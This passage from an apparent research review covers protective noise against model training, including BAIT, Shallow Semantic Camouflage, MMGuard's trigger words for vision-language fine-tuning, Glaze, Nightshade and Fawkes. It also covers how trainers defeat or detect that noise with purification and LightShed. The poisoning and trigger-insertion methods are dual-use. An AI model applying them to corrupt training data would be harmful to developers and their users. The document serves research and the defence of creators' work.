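| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

On CIFAR-100, four of the five earlier methods lowered accuracy by less than two points. How badly a method fails depends on the training recipe. Error-minimising noise left a pretrained ResNet-50 at 57.54% on CIFAR-10 in this study, but at 30.76% in the test by Hapuarachchi and Xiong. This study's recipe was also weak, since its pretrained network scored ten points lower on clean CIFAR-10 than the roughly 94% that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch usually reaches.

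The protection is weakest when the earlier training resembles the new task. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.82% after pretraining on ImageNet, 48.58% after CIFAR-100 and 28.33% after SVHN, whose images of house numbers have little in common with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Li and colleagues also replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell steadily. Both results support the idea that earlier learning about the content lets a network overcome the noise.

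### BAIT: noise that has to overrule the content

Having the protector compute the noise on a pretrained surrogate lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.82% to 59.84% for error-minimising noise, and from 74.46% to 56.08% for the robust version. Such a surrogate can soon predict the correct label from the content, so the noise presumably adds little.

BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets) therefore makes the noise compete with the content. It uses one pattern per class and solves a two-level problem:

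min over δ of the average of L(F(xᵢ + δⱼ; θ), j), where θ minimises the average of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), i)

Here xᵢ is a picture of class i, and δⱼ is the pattern of a different class j. The program repeats three steps:

1. It copies the pretrained surrogate and trains the copy for one step on pictures that carry their own class's pattern and their correct labels.
2. It adds another class's pattern to each picture, for example the ship pattern to a cat, and adjusts the pattern so that the copy answers "ship".
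3. It trains the original surrogate for one step with the new patterns.

The pattern added to ship images must make a model predict "ship" whatever the image shows. In the released data it appears only on ships, where it is a stronger signal than the ship itself. The procedure starts with the wrong class that the surrogate model ranks as most likely, then uses randomly chosen wrong classes, and ends with the least likely class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% with the first stage alone and 14.40% with all three.

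Li and colleagues tested BAIT on four pretrained convolutional networks, computing the patterns on the same network each time. Accuracy was 14% to 22% on CIFAR-10 and 21% to 28% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would score 1%. Patterns computed on CIFAR-10 also worked on larger pictures, limiting a ResNet-18 to 24.91% accuracy on a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, compared with 44% to 48% under five earlier methods.

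JPEG compression at quality 20 raised the accuracy of a network trained on BAIT-protected CIFAR-10 pictures only to 27.48%, but quality 10 raised it to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean pictures compressed the same way. Li and colleagues object that such compression visibly damages the pictures, but this doesn't matter to a trainer who only wants an accurate model. They did not test orthogonal projection, an obvious threat to any method that gives each class a fixed pattern. Mixing in clean data also weakens the protection. With 90% of the pictures protected, the network reached 71.88%, compared with 67.57% when it trained on the clean 10% alone.

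### Frozen layers as a filter

A trainer can also freeze some of the pretrained layers during fine-tuning. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tried ten combinations of frozen layers on a ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Noise | From scratch | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Block 1 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
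|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40% | 93.42% | 95.21% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising | 18.47% | 43.15% | 55.48% | 64.93% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.25% | 24.83% | 29.38% | 45.76% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 14.57% | 29.34% | 67.12% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 12.41% | 33.61% | 79.27% |

Freezing the early blocks weakens the protection much more than freezing the late ones, probably because frozen early blocks can't learn to detect the noise. Dang and colleagues had found the same pattern with blocks copied from a network trained on clean pictures.

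Wang and colleagues describe the frozen layers as a filter. They measured how much the noise changes a layer's output Φ, relative to the size of that output:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

In networks trained from scratch on the protected data, this ratio grew from layer to layer, but with frozen early layers it stayed small throughout. The study's proposed explanation is that pretrained early layers respond to the gradual, low-frequency changes that dominate photographs, whereas protective noise has relatively more fine, high-frequency detail. If so, smooth patterns such as Perlin noise should pass through frozen layers more easily, which would fit their strong effect on already trained classifiers, but the study did not test such patterns.

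Wang and colleagues strengthened the filter by attaching small extra classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, so that these layers had to extract features that reveal the content. When they pretrained on CIFAR-100, accuracy against error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.71% to 72.04%, and to 80.57% when the extra classifiers had more influence.

### Noise that resembles content

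A protector who knows the trainer's exact pretrained weights can compute noise for them. In the hardest of the tests with shared weights, this held accuracy to 28%, but with other pretrained weights accuracy rose to 45% or more. Wang and colleagues therefore designed noise that should pass through the early layers of any pretrained network. Their method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage or SSC, adds a penalty to the surrogate's training loss:

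L(F(x + δ; θ), y) + λ · ‖G(x + δ) − G_ref(x)‖²

G is a Gram matrix computed from the outputs of the surrogate's early layers. Each channel in these layers responds to one kind of feature, such as a vertical edge. The matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places, which roughly describes the picture's texture. G_ref is the corresponding matrix for the clean picture, computed from a fixed, pretrained reference network.

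The penalty forces the surrogate's early layers to respond to the noisy picture much as the reference network responds to the clean one, so these layers cannot learn to detect unnatural patterns. The program then adjusts δ to lower the ordinary loss. To succeed, the noise must act through features that occur in natural pictures and affect the later layers, which the trainer is still updating.

The next table compares the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with its accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet and freezing the early layers. All results use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

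| Dataset | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.47% → 65.19% | 17.25% → 50.42% | 12.34% → 32.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.42% → 64.27% | 11.33% → 40.66% | 5.58% → 24.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8.73% → 57.18% | 16.51% → 49.35% | 9.92% → 31.56% |

SSC loses about 20 points of protection on each dataset, less than half as much as ordinary error-minimising noise. Pretraining with the extra classifiers raised accuracy with SSC on CIFAR-10 to between 45% and 55%. It is unclear which layers Wang and colleagues froze in these tests. They write that freezing only the first block weakens protection most, but in their measurements freezing the first two had a larger effect.

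BAIT's figures are lower, but no one has compared the two methods in the same experiment, and Li and colleagues mostly left all layers trainable. They report that BAIT stays relatively effective when early layers are frozen.

### Learning from pairs of views

In contrastive learning, the network trains without labels. In SimCLR, a widely used version, a program makes two random views of every picture by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns each view into a list of features and has to match the two views of the same picture. For a view a whose partner is b, the loss is

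−log( e^(s(a,b)/τ) / sum over k of e^(s(a,k)/τ) )

where s is the cosine similarity of the features, k runs over all the other views in the batch and τ is a constant. The loss is low when a resembles b more than it resembles any other view. Afterwards, the trainer freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its features, using labels.

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* that error-minimising noise has almost no effect on contrastive training. The noise lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 93.79% to 14.74% in supervised training, but only from 90.04% to 89.79% with SimCLR. All cats share the same noise pattern, so it helps a network tell cats from ships but not one cat from another, which the contrastive task also requires. The linear classifier added afterwards is trained on noisy images with labels, so it could still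 use the noise if the SimCLR features contained it. Its high accuracy suggests that they mostly don't.

He, Zha and Katabi, in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022), computed noise that lowers the contrastive loss by making two views of the same picture easy to match without using its content. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 44.9% with SimCLR, 55.1% with MoCo and 56.9% with BYOL. MoCo and BYOL compare the network's output with that of a slowly changing copy of itself, so the noise has to make the views match in both. The noise contains no information about classes, and it does not affect ordinary supervised training.

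Ren and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their transferable noise minimises the contrastive loss plus a term that makes the noise linearly separable by class:

average over pairs of classes of (σᵢ + σⱼ) / dᵢⱼ

Here σᵢ is the average distance of class i's perturbations from their centre, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of classes i and j. If the perturbations of both classes lie 0.4 from their centres on average and the centres are 1.6 apart, the ratio is 0.5. Lower values mean tighter, more widely separated groups. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

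| Noise | Supervised training | SimCLR | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 90.04% | 89.90% | 90.59% |
| Error-minimising | 14.74% | 89.79% | 89.18% | 91.43% |
| Contrastive | about 93% | 47.78% | 44.24% | 30.43% |
| Transferable | about 10% | 52.38% | 63.38% | 35.57% |

The transferable noise is as effective as any other noise against supervised training and only somewhat weaker than purely contrastive noise against the other three. It also works on images it was not made for. When Ren and colleagues applied noise made for CIFAR-10 to a reduced version of SVHN, accuracy was about 10% with their noise and 27.59% with error-minimising noise. This would help a platform that must continuously protect new uploads.

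However, they computed separate noise for each contrastive method and tested it against that same method, while a real protector does not know which one the trainer will use. Wang, Zhu and Gao, in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), avoid running contrastive learning. They found that supervised training partly imitates it when given the strong random alterations used in contrastive learning, so noise computed with an ordinary surrogate trained this way can work against both supervised and contrastive learning.

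Transferable noise does not solve the problem of pretraining. In tests by Li and colleagues, it lowered the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by less than two percentage points.

### Fine-tuning vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question as inputs and writes an answer. If it cannot use one of these inputs during training, it may still learn from the other. *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024) presents a method for protecting pictures and captions against CLIP, a model that learns by matching the two. *To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that generate answers.

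The MMGuard method adds noise of up to 8/255 to the picture and inserts a trigger, a few words chosen by a gradient-based search, into the question. It leaves the answer unchanged. Like error-minimising noise, these changes lower the surrogate's training loss. A second term acts on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. In one version, this term directs attention from the answer to the trigger and to the noisiest parts of the picture. In the other, it only requires attention to differ from its values on clean data.

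Zhao and colleagues prove that if the first version comes close to its target, attention must shift substantially when the trigger is missing. The theorem does not show that the answers get worse.

MMGuard was tested on nine open models with 2 to 11 billion parameters and six question-answering datasets. In the most realistic setting, the trainer fine-tunes a model that the protector did not use as a surrogate. Fine-tuning counts as a failure if accuracy is lower than after fine-tuning on clean data, even if it is not near chance. The table gives results for the first version of MMGuard, and the last column is the loss of accuracy divided by the gain from clean fine-tuning.

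| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Protected fine-tuning | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, TextVQA | 14.5% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, DocVQA | 2.5% | 69.0% | 63.5% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, TextVQA | 54.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, MMStar | 49.7% | 60.7% | 56.3% | 40% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, RealWorldQA | 54.9% | 60.8% | 54.9% | 100% |

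The accuracy losses are all between four and eight points, but they are very different shares of what each model gained from training. InternVL gained nothing from the protected data, while Llama kept over 90% of its gain on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. Some of Llama's gain may come from learning the expected form of answer, which a model can also learn from protected data. The TextVQA and DocVQA scores come in steps of half a point, as they would with 200 test questions, so a loss of six points could be as few as 12 answers.

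Protection was stronger when the trainer fine-tuned the surrogate itself, and often cancelled the whole gain. Cleaning both the picture and the text reduced the loss to under four points. The trigger is also noticeable. Three human experts and three language models rated the text's naturalness at 2.0 out of 3, down from 2.86.

### What clean accuracy leaves out

Low clean accuracy in a network trained from scratch shows that it learned little of use for the task from the protected data. A pretrained model may score well without having learned anything from that data, so its score has to be compared with its score before fine-tuning and with the score it gets when fine-tuned on clean data instead. Li and colleagues do not report the score before fine-tuning, although their ResNet-18 would need at least a new last layer before it could be tested on CIFAR-10.

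Testing noise on a single task can also overstate how well it protects pictures. Ye, Su and Qian, in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), found that noise that makes pictures almost useless for one classification task does not make them useless for several tasks at once. When Li and colleagues used BAIT's noise on a task that involves outlining objects, the overlap with the correct outline fell from 80.9% to 40.0% for aeroplanes but rose from 35.6% to 49.0% for bicycles. A company that trains one model for many purposes could therefore benefit from pictures that are almost useless for one of them.

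### Distance from frontier training

The largest dataset in the MMGuard study has 50,000 examples. The original CLIP, from 2021, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024), 8,000 times as many. Zhao and colleagues did not test training from scratch at that scale. *TextCloak* (2026) applies unlearnable examples to language models, for instruction following and reasoning, but it also addresses fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

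The developer of a frontier model has two further advantages. First, the training data comes from so many owners that any one protector's share is tiny, and even large protected shares rarely harm a model that also has clean data. Second, the developer may keep the model's weights private, so a protector has to compute the noise on smaller open models and hope that it transfers. In the MMGuard tests, transfer even between open models of similar size reduced the effect to a few points.

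## Tools in use, and whether they deter

People use protective noise despite uncertainty about private models. The three best-known tools are free and come from a group at the University of Chicago led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao.

| Tool | What it is meant to prevent | First release | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | Recognition of a person's face | July 2020 | 500,000 by April 2021 |
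| Glaze | Imitation of an artist's style | March 2023 | almost 7 million |
| Nightshade | Training of image generators on scraped pictures | January 2024 | 250,000 in five days |

The Glaze figure comes from University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, which also quotes Zhao's count of five million downloads in the first 21 months. The Nightshade figure comes from The Week's *Nightshade*. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* put total downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million.

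Fawkes version 1.0, a major update, came out in April 2021. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2 for Windows. The group behind Glaze also runs WebGlaze, an invitation-only web service, because many artists work on phones or lack a powerful graphics card. Download counts show how many people want protection, though they may include the same person several times. They don't show how many protected pictures are online or what trainers do with them.

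### How the tools shift features

All three tools move a picture's features towards those of a different picture while limiting the visible change. If Φ(x) is the list of features a surrogate computes for the original picture x, and t is the target picture, the program looks for a δ that makes

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(t)‖

small. The main difference between the tools is the choice of t.

Fawkes alters a portrait so that its features move towards those of another person's face. A company that copies a woman's altered portrait stores her name with features her real face does not have, so a security camera's picture of her should not match the stored record.

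With Glaze, the target is the same artwork in another style. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025), the program chooses that style from artists whose work is in the public domain. The style has to differ enough from the artist's own to protect the work, but not so much that it would need visible noise. A style-transfer model then repaints the artwork in the chosen style, and the program alters the original so that its features move towards those of the repainted version. In Glaze's own example, an AI model might treat a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting in the manner of Jackson Pollock.

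Nightshade changes a picture's apparent subject. It might shift the features a model extracts from a picture of a dog towards those of a generated picture of a cat, while the caption still mentions a dog. A generator that trains on enough of these pairs draws cats when users ask for dogs. The method is similar to targeted error-maximising noise, which also attaches features of the wrong class to a correct label.

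Glaze and Nightshade are also aimed at different trainers. Glaze is meant to stop someone who fine-tunes a generator on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist, most or all of them protected. Nightshade is meant to damage the base model, whose training data are mostly clean. Shan, Ding and colleagues argue in *Nightshade* (2023) that this is feasible because only a small share of the training data relates to any one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dragon" appears in 0.049% of the captions.

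Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 Nightshade pictures can control what SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, draws for one concept. An attack using pictures that were simply mislabelled took 500 to 1,000. Nightshade pictures aimed at "fantasy art" also affected related concepts such as "dragon". After attacks on 250 concepts, the model could no longer produce meaningful images.

0.049% of 600 million is about 294,000 pictures of dragons, so 100 altered pictures would be about one in 3,000. The figure of 100 is easier to believe when a trainer updates an existing model with a smaller batch of new pictures, one of the two cases Shan and colleagues consider. In such a batch, a large share of the pictures of a single concept could be protected.

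### Judging a picture instead of a label

A generated picture has no correct label, so clean accuracy cannot measure the effect of these tools. For Nightshade, researchers ask the damaged model for a dog, and a CLIP-based classifier and human viewers check whether the picture shows one. Style is harder to judge. In the original Glaze study, people judged whether an imitation had succeeded, and said it had failed in 4% of cases when the artist's pictures were unprotected and succeeded in 6% when they were protected.

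Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, made a direct comparison instead. They fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator from 2022, on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. One version was trained on unprotected pictures and the other on protected ones. Both then generated pictures of the same ten subjects, such as a shoe or an astronaut on a horse. For each pair, five paid online participants chose the better picture and, in a separate study, the one closer to the artist's style.

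The success rate is the share of choices that favoured the imitation made from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked almost perfectly.

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1 and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze lost much of its effect even when no one tried to remove the protection. With an ordinary fine-tuning program that differed slightly from the one Glaze's makers had used, forgers' success rate was 30%, whereas the original study's figures imply at most 10%. A rate of 30% is still well below 50%, so Glaze did hinder forgers who took no countermeasures.

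The most effective countermeasure was noisy upscaling, a form of diffusion purification. It adds random noise to each protected picture, then runs the picture through a ready-made model that enlarges pictures and removes noise. This brought the median success rate to 40% or slightly more for each of the three tools. Each artist's rate is based on 50 choices, so a result of 40% for a single artist is hard to distinguish from 50%.

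When Hönig and colleagues picked the best of four countermeasures for each picture, the results were better than the imitations made from unprotected art. That comparison is less fair, because they made only one attempt per picture with the unprotected art, and a forger can make several attempts whether or not the art is protected.

The participants were not artists; most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice failures of style that other people miss, although most people who buy art are not artists either. The tools also protected some artists much better than others, often because the generator imitated the better-protected artists poorly even from unprotected pictures. Artists cannot check before publishing how well the tools will protect their work.

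### The makers' reply

Zhao's group had already tested an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, and disputed it. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, December 2023) reported several limitations, including that the evaluation relied on automatic scores and that IMPRESS did little for artists who were not already well represented in the generator's training data. Neither objection applies to noisy upscaling, because people judged its results and its success rate was similar for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%).

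In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It argued that the method also destroys part of the artwork, because the upscaling model has to estimate many of the original pixels after noise is added. The damage is worst in faces, textured paintings and high-contrast pictures, and slight in flat colours and smooth backgrounds. After Hönig and colleagues shared their program, the team acknowledged that it produced better pictures than the team's own implementation of the method.

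The team then released Glaze 2.1 with changes meant to resist noisy upscaling. The team's evidence for the improvement is a set of sample pictures, which cannot be compared with the success rates from the user study.

Researchers disagree about whether to offer artists imperfect protection. The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. It expects artists to update the tool and protect their pictures again when necessary. Hönig and colleagues object that a false sense of security may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. Neither side measured how the tools affect what artists publish.

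Updating Glaze protects only the copies an artist uploads from then on, so the tool is only partly like a firewall, whose updates protect everything behind it from the next attack.

### LightShed and the structure of the noise

A trainer who could recognise protected pictures could delete or clean them. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a system for both. Because the protection tools are public, they could use them to generate training examples, a weakness that BridgePure also exploits. They then trained an autoencoder to ignore a picture's content and reproduce only the protective noise. If the reproduced noise is detailed enough, as measured by its entropy, the program flags the picture as protected and subtracts the noise.

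LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and did not wrongly flag any unprotected ones. A single model could recognise several kinds of protection, including Glaze. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use such tools still risk having their work used for training without consent.

Martin and colleagues' analysis helps explain why one detector can work for several tools. They examined how a detection model represents protected pictures, which parts of the picture influence its output, and how the noise added by the tools is distributed over coarse and fine detail. The noise from both Glaze and Nightshade was structured, followed the content of the picture and had low entropy, meaning that it was fairly predictable. Much of its energy lay along the picture's dominant directions, such as those of its strongest edges. A network can learn such regularities from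 examples and recognise them in new pictures.

Using both tools on one picture, as an artist might to get both kinds of protection, made the noise easier to detect. Martin and colleagues also found that protected pictures stayed grouped by content in the features they examined. Those features came from a detector, so this does not show that the tools fail to mislead generators.

The results suggest that better tools could use noise that has higher entropy and varies across the picture. The Glaze team keeps its program closed to make attacks harder to design, but LightShed needs only the program's output, which anyone with access to the tool can produce.

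### Why stored pictures lose their protection

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues base their case on the dynamic game described earlier, in which the protector commits to the noise once, while the trainer can wait for a model that resists it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes (2026)* likewise argues that owners have only one chance to protect their pictures against editing by image generators.

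Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021, on over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They protected all the stored pictures of one celebrity at a time, for 20 celebrities. The recognition system gave each new picture the name attached to the most similar stored picture. With an older network called WebFace, the tools raised the error rate for the protected person from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

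The original version of Fawkes barely affected any network except WebFace, which it had used as its surrogate. Version 1.0 used a newer surrogate and raised that network's error rate to 100%. It also worked on several established networks, but failed on MagFace, which appeared in March 2021. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces.

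These failures are weaker evidence of decay over time than they seem. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, and the original Fawkes failed even on networks older than itself. The failures show that the noise transferred poorly to other networks, whether or not those networks were newer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested decay more directly by computing adversarial examples against four ImageNet networks available in 2015. The examples fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. However, that experiment altered the inputs to models that were already trained, so it does not measure whether protection of training data weakens over time.

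The case against repairing old protection is stronger. Suppose the woman had protected half of her online pictures with the original Fawkes and the other half with version 1.0. In a test of this kind, the error rate on the surrogate for version 1.0 was only 6%, compared with 100% when version 1.0 was used alone. The system needs just one stored picture that resembles her new one, so it can identify her from the badly protected half. For the same reason, a single unprotected photograph can greatly reduce the protection.

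The trainer can also defeat the tools without waiting for better networks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on pictures of half the celebrities and fine-tuned WebFace to recognise the same person with and without the noise. Users of the tools were then no harder to recognise than anyone else. Giving each user a secret kind of noise might prevent this, but nobody had found a way to do so, and it would not help against better networks released later.

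A more robust network may be slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures, which could make a company reluctant to use it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this drop in accuracy by running MagFace first and the robust network only when MagFace's confidence was low. Fewer than 2% of unprotected pictures went through both networks, and overall accuracy was at least as high as with MagFace alone.

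Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used carefully prepared pictures and only one protected person at a time in their tests, which may have made the trainer's task easier. But many people have photographs online from before 2020, and a company could store only those and match new pictures against them. No later tool could prevent this. The researchers therefore call for laws against intrusive face recognition rather than for better noise.

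The makers of the artists' tools accept much of this. Glaze's website cites Radiya-Dixit and colleagues and describes the tool as "not a permanent solution". Nightshade's makers also expect it to lose its effect eventually, according to The American Genius. They value even temporary protection, since an artist may be losing commissions now while lawsuits and legislation take years. Hönig and colleagues reply that their best methods for defeating the tools used only techniques that existed before the tools came out, so a forger who knew about those techniques could have used them from the start.

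### The argument from cost

Nightshade's developers do not claim that it can stop training altogether. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), they point out that trainers can ignore an artist's request to be left out because nobody can check or enforce it. Noise would give trainers a reason of their own to respect such requests. The stated goal is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing pictures from their creators becomes worthwhile. Shawn Shan, one of the developers, told The Markup in *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) that this could give companies and artists an incentive to work together.

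Adding noise to a picture deters unauthorised training only if using the protected picture costs the trainer more than a licence would. The trainer can train on the picture and accept the damage to the model, delete the picture, or remove the noise and then train on it. Because the noise can be removed, it adds at most the cost of cleaning to the price of a usable picture, unless the cleaned version is worth much less than the original.

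Shan and colleagues cite a cost of $600,000 for the 150,000 hours of GPU time used to train the first Stable Diffusion model, or $4 an hour. Suppose a detector can check 100 pictures a second on one GPU. Checking all 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic would then take about 1,700 hours and cost $6,700, roughly 1% of the cost of training. If 1% of the pictures were protected and each took five seconds to clean, cleaning them would cost another $33,000, or about half a cent each. The speeds and the protected share are assumptions, but a licence would have to be extremely cheap to compete with that price.

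Supporters and critics of the tools disagree about each part of this calculation:

- **Detection:** Shan told The Markup that protected data are very hard to separate from the rest. The later results for LightShed contradict this for the version of Nightshade it was tested on. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also detected Fawkes and LowKey pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, including pictures of people their detector had never encountered. They add that a false alarm costs a trainer little, since it only means losing one usable picture.
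- **Removal:** Supporters expect cleaning to damage the pictures and to become harder as the tools improve. A new version might force trainers to build a new detector, which takes skilled work as well as GPU time. Critics point to free programs that already do the job, and a trainer can spread the cost of a new detector over millions of pictures.
- **Protected share:** For Glaze, supporters assume that most of an artist's pictures are protected, and for Nightshade that a modest number can spoil a concept. Critics assume that trainers have plenty of clean pictures, including old ones. Shan agrees that Nightshade can't affect pictures that a company collected before the artist used it.

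Protected pictures probably make up a small share of training data overall. Even if each of seven million Glaze downloads had led to ten protected pictures online, the total would be 70 million, or 1.4% of a dataset with five billion pictures. The share could be much higher among pictures by a single artist or of a rare subject. The cost argument is therefore more convincing for a specialised collection that a trainer cannot replace than for ordinary pictures of dogs.

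A protector who only wants to be left out of the training data can succeed even if the trainer detects the perturbation. If a trainer finds the woman's Fawkes-altered portrait suspicious and deletes it, she has what she wanted, even though the model suffers no damage. But a trainer will delete pictures only if cleaning them is not worth the effort. Detection can also expose the protector. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that the police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

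### What trainers have done

Evidence of deterrence would have to come from the developers who train models. For example, a developer might exclude protected pictures, buy licences or stop collecting from certain websites, and say that the noise was the reason. Public behaviour alone is hard to interpret, because a company that quietly filters out protected pictures looks the same from outside as one that has never noticed them.

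Developers have other reasons to change their practice. According to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images offered to cover their users' legal costs only for generators trained on pictures they had the right to use. This is a clear incentive to license pictures, but it comes from copyright law. According to the LightShed website, OpenAI has announced safeguards for prompts that ask for a living artist's style. These limit what users can request, and no evidence links them to protective noise.

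Legal pressure has also grown since then. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data and respect machine-readable copyright reservations. If a developer now buys more licences, it will be difficult to tell how much of the change is due to perturbations in the data rather than to the law.

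The same survey, from August 2026, distinguishes between laboratory tests, external tests (such as those with human users or commercial services) and sustained use. Of the 48 methods in its table of unlearnable examples, only three, including Glaze, have an external evaluation. Another 17 have no evidence about deployment, and most of the rest, including Nightshade, have only a described application. A different table records that Fawkes runs on the user's own device before upload, but not how well it works there. The survey does not rate Glaze, Nightshade or Fawkes for resistance to an informed trainer.

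Zhang and colleagues recommend giving up the promise of complete prevention and measuring how much protection increases the data, computing time or model queries a trainer needs. That would directly test the makers' argument. An experimenter could give a trainer a budget and a collection of protected pictures, allow any available countermeasure, and compare the cost of reaching a given quality with the price of licensed pictures. Download counts and accuracy after ordinary training cannot provide that comparison.
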